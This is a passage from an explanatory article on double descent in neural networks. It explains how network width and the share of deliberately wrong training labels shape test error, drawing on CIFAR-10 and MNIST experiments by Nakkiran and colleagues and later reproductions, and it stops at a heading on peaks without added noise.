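# Double descent in neural networks trained on noisy labels: how network width and the share of wrong labels shape test error

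## Background: wrong labels, network width and the interpolation threshold

Double descent is a pattern in how a machine-learning model's error on new data changes as the model gets bigger. The error falls, rises to a peak at about the size where the model first fits all of its training data, and then falls again. In neural networks, the peak is most pronounced when some training examples have wrong labels. A larger share of wrong labels makes the peak higher and moves it to a bigger network. The second fall is surprising because standard statistical reasoning predicts that a model big enough to fit wrong labels will do badly on new data, and that a still bigger one will do worse.

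In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) named double descent and showed it in simple models and small networks. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) then found it in the kinds of deep networks used in practice. The effect was strongest when they had deliberately corrupted some of the training labels.

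### Training, testing and widening a network

A classifier takes an input, usually a small photograph in these experiments, and outputs one of K classes. Many of the results use CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 held out from training for testing. Training starts with random values for the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and changes them in many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the outputs match the labels of the training images. Test error is the share of test images that the trained network classifies wrongly, and test accuracy is one minus test error. Training error is the same share for the training images. With ten equally common classes, random guessing gives a test error of 90%.

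Width, written k, is the number of units in each layer of the network. In a convolutional network, it is the number of channels. Each channel comes from sliding one small filter over the whole image. Depth, the number of layers, stays fixed while k varies. The simpler of the two image networks that Nakkiran and colleagues used has four convolutional layers with k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels, so k sets the size of the whole network. Every channel in one layer connects to every channel in the next, so doubling k roughly quadruples the number of parameters. This network has about 39,000 parameters at k = 10 and 1,558,026 at k = 64.

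### Why statisticians expected a U

Suppose the same kind of model is trained on many training sets of the same size. Bias is the error of the average of the resulting models, and variance is the spread of the individual models around that average. A very small model has high bias because it cannot represent anything close to the truth. A larger model can follow the data more closely, which lowers the bias, but it also fits the peculiarities of its training set, including wrong labels. Its variance is higher because a different training set would have produced a noticeably different model. The total error, which is the sum of the two, therefore falls and then rises as the model grows.

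*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) traces the tradeoff between bias and variance back at least to the statistician Grenander, who called it an "uncertainty principle" in 1952, and credits a 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues with making it popular among neural network researchers. According to the 2019 paper, the claim that the tradeoff holds for every kind of model is only a hypothesis, and much of its appeal is that it feels intuitive.

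Theory also seemed to support the U and favour small models, but it did not show that error must rise with capacity. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2021) gives the standard guarantee for a two-class problem, which is that the expected gap between training error and true error is at most 4√(V log(n+1)/n). In this bound, n is the number of training examples and V is the capacity of the model class, meaning the largest number of points to which the class can assign every possible labelling. The bound rises with V, but the error itself need not. With n = 50,000, the bound exceeds 1 once V is above about 290. The gap between two error rates can never be larger than 1, so beyond that point the bound gives no information. A network that can fit 50,000 arbitrary labels has a V far above 290, so the right-hand side of the U was an extrapolation for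 such networks.

### Interpolation and its threshold

A network interpolates its training set when it fits every training label, including the wrong ones, so its training error is about zero. The interpolation threshold is the smallest width at which a given training procedure achieves this. Locating the threshold requires measuring training error, since the number of parameters alone does not determine it.

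Nakkiran and colleagues define the same threshold by training set size. A training procedure's effective model complexity is the largest number of training examples on which it reaches, on average, a training error no greater than a small tolerance, which they set at 0.1 by rule of thumb. A network is at the threshold when this number equals the size of its training set. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026), a theoretical study of a solvable network, likewise places the threshold at the largest training set whose noisy labels the model can fit exactly.

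A linear regression model with N coefficients can match any n labels once N reaches n, except in degenerate cases, such as when the same input appears twice with different labels. In neural networks, the threshold also depends on other things, including the loss. Belkin and colleagues trained with squared loss, which reaches zero only when each of the K outputs hits an exact value for each example. They therefore expected the threshold near n × K parameters and found it there. With 4,000 MNIST handwritten digits and ten classes, that is 40,000 parameters, or about 50 units in a single hidden layer. Zero classification error on the training set is a weaker requirement, since the labeled class only has to get the largest output.

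The interpolation threshold also depends on the data. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, started with networks that could fit their training set and shrank them until training failed. For random inputs with random labels, the minimum number of parameters needed to fit the data grew in proportion to the number of examples. For classifying MNIST digits as odd or even, the minimum was much smaller and grew more slowly.

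In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured how many training examples a network can fit. They trained each network on a small sample and, if it reached 100% training accuracy, retrained it from scratch on a larger one, until it failed. When the labels were correct, convolutional networks fitted more images than they had parameters. They fitted significantly fewer images when the labels were random. The optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into parameter changes, also mattered. Stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch, fitted more correctly labelled examples than gradient descent on the full training set, but this advantage vanished when the labels were random.

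Even the two measurements of capacity differ slightly. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues accepted only runs that had reached a minimum of the loss, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues fixed the length of training in advance, so by their measure a network gains capacity just by training for longer.

A training set with some wrong labels falls between one with correct labels and one with random labels. A network of a given width should therefore fit fewer of its examples than if all the labels were correct, and the interpolation threshold should move to a larger width. Nakkiran and colleagues observed this shift.

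### Two conventions for label noise

Researchers use "20% label noise" to mean different things. Nakkiran and colleagues keep each training label with probability 1 − p and otherwise replace it with one of the K − 1 incorrect classes, chosen uniformly. The label noise ratio p is therefore the share of wrong labels, up to chance. They draw the noise once, before training, so an image of a cat labeled "truck" keeps that label in every pass through the data and in every shifted or mirrored copy. Because the label stays fixed, a large enough network can fit it. If the noise were redrawn in each pass, there would be no fixed wrong labels to fit.

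Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, follow the other common convention. With probability q they replace a label by a class drawn uniformly from all K, the correct one included. One replacement in K therefore changes nothing, and the share of labels that end up wrong is

p = q(K − 1)/K.

With ten classes, q = 20% makes 18% of the labels wrong, and getting 20% wrong labels takes a q of about 22%. The difference is small, but it makes a comparison of peak positions less precise when two papers both report "20%" but one means q and the other means the share of wrong labels.

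The conventions produce different kinds of labels at 100%. With ten classes, setting q = 100% makes every label random, so a tenth are still right and the labels carry no information about the image. Setting p = 100% makes every label wrong, but the labels are still informative because each one rules out a class. Under this convention, the labels carry no information at p = 90%.

### Noisy and clean test labels

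An experimenter can also leave the test labels correct (clean) or corrupt them in the same way as the training labels (noisy), and the same network has a different test error in each case. Nakkiran and colleagues use noisy test labels in their opening figure and clean ones in the rest.

Let e be the error on clean test labels, and let each test label change to a uniformly chosen wrong class with probability p, independently of the image's content.

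- A prediction that matches the true class, which happens with probability 1 − e, counts as an error when the noise has changed the label. That has probability p.
- A prediction that misses the true class, which happens with probability e, counts as an error unless the noise has happened to pick the very class that the network predicted. That coincidence has probability p/(K − 1).

Adding the two cases gives

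noisy error = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p/(K − 1)) = p + e(1 − pK/(K − 1)).

With p = 15% and K = 10, the factor in front of e is 1 − 0.15 × 10/9, or about 0.833. A clean error of 10% becomes 15% + 8.3% = 23.3%, a clean error of 25% becomes 35.8%, and a perfect classifier's error becomes 15%.

The noisy error thus increases linearly with the clean error as long as p is below (K − 1)/K. The slope and intercept depend only on the noise ratio and the number of classes, so the two errors fall and rise together as width grows and peak at the same width. In the example, a gap of 15 percentage points between valley and peak in the clean error shrinks to 12.5 in the noisy error, so peak heights from different papers are comparable only after conversion to the same type of error. The relation holds on average over draws of the noise, and values measured on 10,000 test images will scatter around it by a few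 tenths of a point.

Cheng and Spiegel derive the same relation in terms of q. They also show that no similar relation holds for cross-entropy, the loss used to train most of these networks, because its value on noisy labels depends on the probabilities the network assigns to all the classes.

### Sightings before the name

Belkin and colleagues suggested that the second descent may have gone unnoticed for so long partly because of common practices in statistics and machine learning. Classical statistics mostly worked with a small, fixed set of features. Where it used richer models, it nearly always smoothed them, which hides the peak. People who trained neural networks usually stopped when the error on held-out data stopped improving, which also hides it. The peak also occupies a narrow range of model sizes, so a coarse sweep can miss it.

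Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, replied that earlier researchers had noticed the peak. In 1989 Vallet and colleagues found it in experiments on artificial data. They kept the number of features fixed, varied the number of examples, and used a linear classifier that takes the solution with the smallest coefficients among all those with the smallest training error. A year later Opper and colleagues, using methods from statistical physics, proved for particular settings that this classifier improves as soon as the ratio of examples to features moves away from one in either direction. By 2000 Duin had plotted error against the number of features on real data and obtained curves much like those that Belkin and colleagues later published. Loog and colleagues also note that in the same early work the linear support vector machine, which fits by a different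 rule, showed no peak, so the peak depends on how the model is fitted as well as on its size.

Work on neural networks came later. In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani and Saxe (2017) calculated that overtraining a linear network does the most harm when its effective number of parameters equals the number of training examples, and less when the network is smaller or larger. Their simulations of small non-linear networks confirmed this. Spigler and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on MNIST. As the networks grew, the test error rose to a sharp peak at the size where training first succeeded, then declined slowly. They compared this threshold to jamming, the density at which packed grains can no longer avoid touching one another.

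In a paper that first circulated in 2018, Belkin and colleagues claimed that all this is one general curve, with the textbook U as its left-hand part. Their clearest case was random Fourier features, a model that passes the input through N randomly chosen wave functions and fits only the weights on them. With 10,000 MNIST digits, the test error peaked at N = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability. As N increased further, the error fell below the lowest point of the U.

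They attributed the second fall in test error to the size of the coefficients. A model with more features than it needs can fit the same data in many ways, and the fitting rule picks the solution with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smoother. In a toy example with ten data points, the coefficients had a norm (overall size) of about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000.

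Random forests, which average many decision trees, gave a similar curve, but its horizontal axis shows the number of leaves in one tree up to the threshold and the number of trees in the average after it. This change makes the forests weaker evidence about model size than the random features.

The evidence from neural networks was modest. The networks had a single hidden layer, and results below the threshold varied so much between random starts that Belkin and colleagues initialized each larger network with the trained weights of a smaller one. Without this step the curve was noisier, but double descent was still visible. It had yet to be tested at scale whether deep convolutional networks would show the same curve and how deliberately wrong labels would affect it.

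## The width experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues

To find out whether deep convolutional networks follow the same curve, Nakkiran and colleagues built families of networks that differed only in width. They trained each network with the same procedure and plotted training and test error against the width parameter k. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, test error showed at most a plateau near the interpolation threshold. When they corrupted some of the training labels, test error peaked there instead.

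### The networks and the training recipe

Nakkiran and colleagues based their main family of networks on ResNet18, a widely used image classifier with 18 layers. In a ResNet, shortcut connections add the input of a small block of layers to the block's output, which makes deep networks easier to train. The layers form four stages, to which they gave k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels. The standard ResNet18 has k = 64 and about 11 million parameters. At k = 1, the output layer receives only eight numbers per image to classify it into one of ten classes.

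The second family is the plainer network with four convolutional layers, which follows the same rule for its widths but has no shortcuts. Pooling steps between the layers keep only the largest value in each small patch, eventually shrinking a 32 × 32 image to one value per channel. At k = 64 the network is about a seventh the size of the standard ResNet18, but it can still classify more than 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

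Both families minimise cross-entropy, which for one image is −ln q, where q is the probability that the network assigns to the image's label. The ResNets train with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size separately for each parameter, at a constant learning rate of 0.0001 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set). Each step uses a batch of 128 images, so an epoch takes 391 steps and the whole run about 1.56 million. Most of the plain networks train with stochastic gradient descent, without momentum, for 500,000 steps, or roughly 1,280 epochs. At step t the learning rate is

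0.1/√(1 + ⌊t/512⌋),

which has fallen to about 0.003 by the end. By default there is no weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and no dropout (random switching-off of units during training).

Nakkiran and colleagues chose these settings because they optimise well and need no tuning for each experiment. Only width therefore changes along any one curve, and the smallest network trains for as many steps as the largest. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) still uses this recipe for a ResNet18 trained with wrong labels, including the learning rate, the batch size and the 4,000 epochs.

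In the ResNet experiments the training images also vary from epoch to epoch. The program pads each image by four pixels on every side, cuts out a random 32 × 32 window and mirrors it half the time. With 81 window positions and two orientations, each image has 162 versions. A wrong label stays with its image in all of them, so the network has to reproduce the label for each version, which is harder than fitting a single image.

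### What training error reveals about wrong labels

The best-known curve in the paper shows ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise, which means about 7,500 of the 50,000 training labels are wrong.

Take the images of cats. On average 85 in every 100 carry the label "cat", and the other 15 are spread over nine classes, fewer than two in each. A network that cannot tell one cat photograph from another does best by giving all of them the same answer, "cat", with a probability of 85%. If it does this for every class, its training error is 15% and its training loss is

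−0.85 ln 0.85 − 0.15 ln(0.15/9) ≈ 0.75 nats.

To get below either figure, the network has to memorise, by treating mislabelled images differently from the correctly labelled images that resemble them.

Training error also gives a lower limit on how many wrong labels the network has memorised. If the training error is e, the network fails to reproduce 50,000e of the training labels, so it reproduces at least 7,500 − 50,000e of the wrong ones.

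| Training error | Labels the network misses | Wrong labels it reproduces, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7,500 | 0 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 2,500 (33%) |
| 5% | 2,500 | 5,000 (67%) |
| 1% | 500 | 7,000 (93%) |
| 0% | 0 | 7,500 (100%) |

A network that misses some correct labels must have memorised more wrong ones than the table gives. As a rule of thumb, Nakkiran and colleagues count a training error of 10% as close enough to zero. At 15% noise, a network can meet that standard with two thirds of the wrong labels still unfitted.

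### The curve at 15% noise, stage by stage

Each point on the plot is the mean of five runs with different random starting parameters. The test labels are noisy, so a perfect classifier would have a test error of about 15%, and every rise and fall looks about a sixth smaller than it would with clean test labels. Nakkiran and colleagues published the curve without a table of error values, so the widths given below for the valley and the peak are approximate and come from replications at similar noise ratios.

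Among the narrowest networks, training error and test error fall together as k grows. These networks are too small to separate the ten classes well, and they fail to fit many correct labels and nearly all of the wrong ones. An extra channel helps them learn patterns that many images share, such as the outline of a ship. Wrong labels follow no such pattern, because the noise spreads them evenly over the other classes. The noise therefore does limited harm at this stage, and the most common label among similar images is still the right one.

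Then test error rises while training error keeps falling. The network now has enough capacity to fit individual images, and the easiest training errors left to remove are increasingly those on wrongly labelled images. Fitting the wrong labels distorts its predictions for similar unseen images. Test error is lowest at the width where this damage begins to outweigh the gains from learning the classes better, which need not be the width where training error crosses 15%.

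Evidence that networks fit correct labels before wrong ones comes mostly from following a single network through training. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels corrupted and tracked how often it gave the true class for the mislabelled images. That share rose in the first few epochs, then dropped to zero as the network learned to reproduce the wrong labels. At its best point the network classified about 80% of the training images correctly, although only 60% of the labels it had trained on were right. The experiment did not vary width, so applying its result to width is an analogy. It seems a fair one, since both longer training and greater width allow a network to fit more examples.

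Test error peaks at about the width where training error gets close to zero. At that width, the network has just enough capacity to fit the last wrong labels. To test this match more widely, Nakkiran and colleagues recorded both errors for every combination of width and training time. In their longer account of the work, they report that the ridge of high test error coincides with the contour along which models start to interpolate.

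An independent reproduction trained ResNet18s at k = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. At 10% noise, k = 8 did worse than k = 16, which did worse than k = 4. That puts the peak between 4 and 16 and the valley near 4. At 20% noise, *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) located the interpolation threshold of similar ResNets at a width of 18, with the peak in test error at a slightly smaller width. The peak of the 15% curve should therefore lie between 4 and 18 channels, far below the 64 of the standard network.

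The small gap between peak and threshold also appears in the plots of Nakkiran and colleagues. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* attributes it to width being a coarse measure of size, since going from 17 to 18 channels adds about 12% to the number of parameters. Another possible explanation, based on the table above, is that most of the damage occurs before training error reaches zero, since the network has memorised at least two thirds of the wrong labels by the time training error falls to 5%.

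Beyond the peak, training error stays at about zero and test error falls again, all the way to k = 64. Each of these networks reproduces practically all 7,500 wrong labels, yet the one with k = 64 does better on new images than the one with k = 10. In the reproduction at 10% noise, the networks with k = 32 and k = 64 also have lower test error than the one at the valley, k = 4.

### The same shape in other networks

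As with the ResNets, the plain convolutional network's test error fell, rose to a peak around the interpolation threshold, and fell again. This happened at 10% and 20% label noise, with and without shifted and mirrored copies of the images. The network has no shortcut connections and was not trained with Adam, so the peak requires neither.

Cheng and Spiegel reran the plain network in 2026 at thirteen widths from 1 to 64, with 20% of the labels redrawn at random. They trained eight networks per width for 200,000 steps, without shifting or mirroring the images. They also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using the other images in the batch, with a version that treats each image separately. The average classification error still peaked near the threshold. Training loss approached zero there and stayed close to it at every larger width.

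Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, repeated the experiment on the convolutional network, on ResNet18 and on a much smaller network with one hidden layer, which they trained on 4,000 MNIST digits. At 10% and 20% noise, the small network went through the same stages. Training and test error both fell at first, then test error rose as training error converged to zero, and fell again beyond the peak.

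With no added noise, the small network's training error was close to zero at about 15 hidden units, or roughly 12,000 parameters. Belkin and colleagues needed 40,000 parameters on the same number of digits, under the stricter squared loss.

Some recent sweeps depart further from the original training setup. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) trained ResNet18s at sixteen widths for 400 epochs, a tenth of the original length, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a smoothly declining learning rate. It splits test error into a term for the quality of the network's internal representation and a term for how often the network's answer disagrees with a separate decoder's. The representation term changes monotonically as width grows, while the disagreement term peaks near the interpolation threshold.

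Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, gives figures for a complete curve, but of test loss, which can be high even when a network classifies most images correctly. Ma trained ResNet18s on 12,500 CIFAR-10 images with noisy labels, a quarter of the full set. Average test loss over three runs was 2.56 nats at k = 2, 5.30 at k = 4 and 2.36 at k = 32, so the widest network had slightly lower loss than the network at k = 2. On 5,000 images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the figures were 6.43 at k = 2, 9.34 at k = 4 and 5.77 at k = 16. The peaks come at a smaller width than in the full-sized experiments, as expected with fewer labels to fit.

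### What a reproduction has to get right

Huang and colleagues reran the 15% experiment with the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. Ordinary training produced a clear double descent, which they used as the baseline for a method that avoids it.

The reproduction with seven widths comes from *Reproducing deep double descent*, a blog post by a programmer who was new to machine learning and at first wrote the code without consulting existing versions. The programmer ranked the widths by eye from a colour plot. The post is useful mainly for its account of mistakes that are easy to make, several of which would hide double descent.

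- The program computed the wrong labels but did not apply them correctly to the training data. Without wrong labels a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 shows no peak, so this mistake looks just like a failure to replicate.
- The usual ResNet18 expects images of 224 × 224 pixels and begins by shrinking them sharply. On images of 32 × 32 pixels this throws away most of the detail. The paper does not mention the change, and the programmer found it only in the published code.
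- "Test error" in the paper means the share of images that the network misclassifies. The programmer first took it for test loss and spent hours trying to bring the loss down to the values in the plots.
- The ready-made ResNet18 in a popular software library does not allow a change of width, and it orders the operations inside a block differently from the version that Nakkiran and colleagues used. The programmer had to copy and modify the code.

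After these corrections, the post reports no double descent without label noise and clear double descent at 10% and 20% noise. At 20%, the network with k = 8 did worse than even the network with k = 2.

Seven widths are enough to show that a peak exists, but not to locate it precisely. The programmer chose so few because of the training time. At ten seconds per epoch on a laptop, training 64 widths at five noise ratios for 4,000 epochs would have taken nearly five months.

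### The authors' explanation

Nakkiran and colleagues offer what they call an intuition for the peak. At the interpolation threshold, they suggest, there is "effectively only one model that fits the train data". That model can only just fit the training set, so forcing it to reproduce even a few wrong labels spoils its predictions everywhere. Far above the threshold, many models fit every training label. Some of these also do well on new images, and stochastic gradient descent tends to find one of them. OpenAI's summary of the work adds that it does so "for reasons we don't yet understand".

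The claim that "only one model" fits the training data at the threshold cannot be literally true of a network, because swapping two channels changes the parameters but not the output. The claim has to be about the functions that a network of that size can compute, which Nakkiran and colleagues did not count. Their support for it is that it has been proved for linear models and that combining the votes of five networks helped most near the threshold.

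In their longer account, Nakkiran and colleagues illustrate the intuition behind double descent by fitting polynomials to noisy points from a cubic curve. A straight line misses many of the points, while a cubic does very well. As the degree grows further, the fit to the true curve gets worse, until the polynomial has just enough terms to pass through every point and swings wildly between them. A polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, also passes through every point but stays close to the true curve.

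A reader of that account noticed that the result depends on which building blocks are used to write the polynomials. The original fit used Legendre polynomials, a standard set in which the higher-degree members are smaller in overall size. The one of degree m has size √(2/(2m + 1)), so a term of degree 1,000 needs a coefficient about 17 times as large as a term of degree 3 to contribute as much to the curve. Gradient descent started from zero tends towards small coefficients, so it favours the low degrees and a smooth result. When the reader rescaled the building blocks to equal size, the high-degree fit overfitted badly.

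The authors agreed and tried the rescaled version. At degree 10,000 the fit was a fairly smooth curve with narrow spikes at the data points. At degree 20 the fit was bad nearly everywhere, and its test error was much higher. The peak therefore remained after rescaling, but how well the largest models did depended on which of the many fitting solutions the procedure selected. Explaining the second descent requires knowing why training selects a good solution as well as knowing that many solutions exist, and the authors said they did not understand this selection for deep networks.

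Nakkiran and colleagues also doubt that label noise itself causes double descent. If the wrong labels came from a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn, they would strictly speaking not be noise, because a classifier that knew the rule would make no errors. The network still could not distinguish them from random mistakes, so its error curve would be the same. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that wrong labels are a proxy for any mismatch between the data and what the model can represent. This thought experiment is persuasive, and it fits their finding that some networks show a peak on CIFAR-100 with no added noise.

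### Limits of the design

The image experiments with deep networks all use 32 × 32 pixel images in ten or a hundred classes. The translation experiments use up to 200,000 sentence pairs but no added noise, so the paper has no test of wrong labels on a large dataset. The noise in the image experiments is artificial. Every wrong class is equally likely whatever the image shows, whereas people who label photographs confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks. CIFAR-10 also contains some labelling mistakes of its own, as Gu and colleagues point out, so the stated noise ratio covers only the noise that the experimenters added.

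Nakkiran and colleagues trained for 4,000 epochs, about forty times the usual length for a ResNet, so that every network would fit the training data as closely as it could. Long training makes the peak easier to see, and it may not appear at all in a run of normal length. They also used the same training recipe for all widths. A learning rate that suits k = 64 may not be the best for k = 4, so the curve doesn't necessarily compare each network at its best.

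Nakkiran and colleagues mention five repeats for the 15% curve, for the plain networks on CIFAR-100 without noise and for part of the work on training set size, but none for their other curves. The repeats in the 15% experiment differ in their random starting parameters, so the spread between them does not show how much the curve would change with a different set of training images. Small differences between neighbouring widths on the unrepeated curves could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the peak itself, since Cheng and Spiegel also found it in the average of eight runs per width.

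## How the peak changes with the noise ratio

The peak in test error is higher and occurs at a larger width when more training labels are wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the label noise ratio, and later groups have reproduced it on other networks and datasets. But more noise does not raise the error at every width, and some networks show a peak even without added label noise.

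### The original sweeps

The 15% curve for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 is one of five, at 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% label noise, which corresponds to between 0 and 10,000 wrong labels out of 50,000. Nakkiran and colleagues also tested ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 and the plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both at 0%, 10% and 20%. Within each set of curves, only the training labels change with the noise level and the test labels stay clean, so the curves are directly comparable.

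| Network and data | No added noise | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | plateau | peak at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% |
| Plain convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | plateau | peak at 10% and 20% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | peak | peak at 10% and 20% |
| Plain convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | peak | not tested |
| Transformers, translation | peak in test loss | not tested |

On CIFAR-10, 2,500 wrong labels are enough to turn the plateau in test error into a peak. Nakkiran and colleagues describe the peak as "more prominent" with noise, but they give no formula for its height or position and don't claim that every increase in noise raises it.

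Adding shifted and mirrored copies of the images to the plain network's training data moved the interpolation threshold to a larger width, because the network had to fit more versions of each image, and the peak moved with it. Peak positions reported at 10% noise in one paper and 20% in another are therefore comparable only if the training recipes match.

Most groups publish their sweeps as plots, so few exact values are available. The most complete set is in Gu's (2024) master's thesis, *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent*, which extends the experiments of Gu and colleagues to heavier noise. These values are for the small networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 MNIST digits with a share q of the labels redrawn from all ten classes.

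| Labels redrawn (q) | Wrong labels | Threshold width | Parameters at the threshold | Widest network (k = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | about 15 | 11,935 | no valley or peak; error falls throughout |
| 20% | 720 | 20 | 15,910 | much lower error than the narrow networks |
| 60% | 2,160 | 40 | 31,810 | about the same loss as the valley at k = 5 |

According to Gu, test accuracy falls by roughly 30% as q rises from 20% to 60%. So heavy noise can cancel most of the gain from the second descent, even for the widest network.

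### Peak height and peak prominence

The peak's height is the test error at the peak, and its prominence is how far the peak rises above the valley. The two can move in opposite directions as the noise ratio changes. Suppose that raising the noise ratio moves the valley from 8% to 15% and the peak from 14% to 19%. The height increases by 5 points, while the prominence falls from 6 points to 4.

Noisy test labels can produce the same effect even when the networks' predictions stay the same. Suppose clean error is 10% at the valley and 20% at the peak. Under the conversion for ten classes, 10% noise in the test labels raises these errors to 18.9% and 27.8%, and 20% noise raises them to 27.8% and 35.6%. Going from 10% to 20% test noise therefore raises the measured peak by 7.8 points and reduces its prominence from 8.9 points to 7.8.

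The peak's height measures how badly the worst width performs. Its prominence measures how much a poor choice of width raises test error, and also determines whether a sweep over widths will reveal the peak.

Nakkiran and colleagues describe the peak's prominence. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) describe its height in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*. The height increased with noise for both networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and the plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Umar and colleagues averaged over independently trained networks and kept the test labels clean.

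In *Reproducing deep double descent*, the ResNet18 with k = 8 had a lower test error than the one with k = 2 at 10% noise, but a higher one at 20% noise. The error near the peak (k = 8) therefore grew more than the error of a very narrow network (k = 2), so the curve changed in shape as well as in level. This is weak evidence because the sweep covered only seven widths with no repeats, but it agrees with the larger sweeps.

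*Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 experiment that varies the number of training images, from 100 to half of the full set, and plots the error against the number of images per parameter. The peak again becomes more pronounced as the noise increases, so this effect doesn't depend on varying the width.

### Why the peak moves to wider networks

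A network can use shared features to fit correct labels but not wrong ones, so each wrong label takes extra capacity to fit. A larger share of wrong labels therefore moves the interpolation threshold, and with it the peak in test error, to a larger width.

One can calculate how much extra information the noise adds. If the image determines the true class, each noisy label with ten classes carries on average

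−(1 − p) log₂(1 − p) − p log₂(p/9) bits

that the image does not supply. At 15% noise this is 1.09 bits, which is the 0.75 nats of training loss that a network cannot get below without memorising. For 50,000 labels, the total is about 22,000 bits at 5% noise, 39,000 at 10%, 54,000 at 15% and 68,000 at 20%. Any network that reproduces all the labels has to store at least that much in its parameters. Real networks need far more room than this minimum, so the figures are useful only for the trend. The first 5 points of noise add 22,000 bits and the step from 15% to 20% adds about 14,000, which suggests that the shift should slow down as the noise grows.

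Plotting test error against width also makes the shift look smaller than it is in parameter count. In the convolutional networks, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width k, so a threshold that needs twice as many parameters appears at a width only about 41% larger.

Nakkiran and colleagues use the shift to rule out some ways of predicting where the peak will be. The VC dimension, the capacity V in the classical bound, depends on which labellings a network could produce, not on the labels in the training set. Adding noise leaves it unchanged, yet the peak moves. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a model class can fit random labels, fails for the same reason. Effective model complexity does change with noise, because its definition uses the labels the network has to fit. It is less of a prediction, though, since finding its value means training networks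 until they fail to fit.

### Where noise does and doesn't raise the error

Umar and colleagues found that, below the threshold, noise slightly reduced the test error on MNIST and made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. They connect this with earlier findings that small networks are hard to train because the loss has many poor minima, and that some randomness during training helps to get past them. They did not test this explanation.

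Gu trained the plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with heavier noise, at q = 40% and 60%, and found a large drop in test accuracy, even in networks wide enough to fit all the training labels. The first stage of the curve was also much shorter, so the networks began to overfit at a smaller width. As noise increases, the valley in test error therefore moves to smaller widths while the peak moves to larger ones, which widens the range in which a bigger network does worse.

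The valley in test error moves because a network trained on more wrong labels uses more of any added capacity to memorise them, so the damage outweighs the gains at a smaller width. Fitting all the wrong labels still takes more capacity than it does when there are fewer of them.

Label noise also raises the test error of wide networks, though less than that of networks at the threshold. Umar and colleagues found that networks trained on noisy labels still had higher test error than those trained on clean labels at widths far beyond the peak. The size of this gap depends on the architecture. Gu and colleagues report that, with added noise, their widest plain networks were 5% more accurate than their widest ResNet18s, even though the ResNets did better at intermediate widths. A ResNet18 fits its training set at a smaller k than the plain network does, but in this case that did not make it more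 robust to wrong labels.

These sweeps suggest that moderate noise harms very narrow networks least and networks near the threshold most. A figure for the harm at 20% noise therefore means little without the network's width.

### Testing for a proportional rule

In solvable linear models, the part of the peak that comes from noise is proportional to the variance of the noise. A similar rule may not hold in neural networks.

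For the height of the peak, such a rule fails at both ends of the noise scale. At zero noise it predicts no peak, but ResNet18 has one on CIFAR-100. At q = 100%, every label is redrawn at random, so no class is tied to any kind of image. With ten classes, a network of any width then gets a tenth of the clean test labels right on average, by symmetry. The error is 90% at every width, so the height is as large as random labels can make it, but the prominence is zero. Prominence must therefore rise with noise at first and then fall as the labels lose their remaining information. The sweeps up to 20% cover only the rise, so they don't locate the turning point.

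Cheng and Spiegel trained networks on fully random labels and found that the test loss still peaks. At k = 14, near the threshold, single networks had an average loss of 8.659 nats, compared with 2.303 nats for giving each of the ten classes the same probability. The networks near the peak were confidently wrong, but the test error doesn't show this because it stays at 90%.

Gu's thresholds allow a rough test of how the peak's position changes with the share of wrong labels. The threshold rises by about 5 units from q = 0% to 20%, and by about 25 from 0% to 60%. The shift is thus about five times as large for three times as many wrong labels, whereas the calculation in bits suggests that its growth should slow as q rises. But the widths are approximate. If the threshold at q = 20% had been 23 instead of 20, the shift would have been almost exactly proportional to the number of wrong labels.

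The experiments of Cheng and Spiegel suggest the opposite. At q = 20%, the test error was still rising between k = 8 and k = 10. If the peak lies close to k = 10 there and close to k = 14 at q = 100%, the number of parameters at the peak roughly doubles, from about 39,000 to 76,000, while the number of wrong labels increases fivefold. This comparison mixes a peak in error with a peak in loss, so it too is only a rough guide. In both sets of results the peak moves to larger networks as noise increases, but they differ on whether the movement speeds up or slows down, and neither supports a simple law.

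### Peaks without added noise

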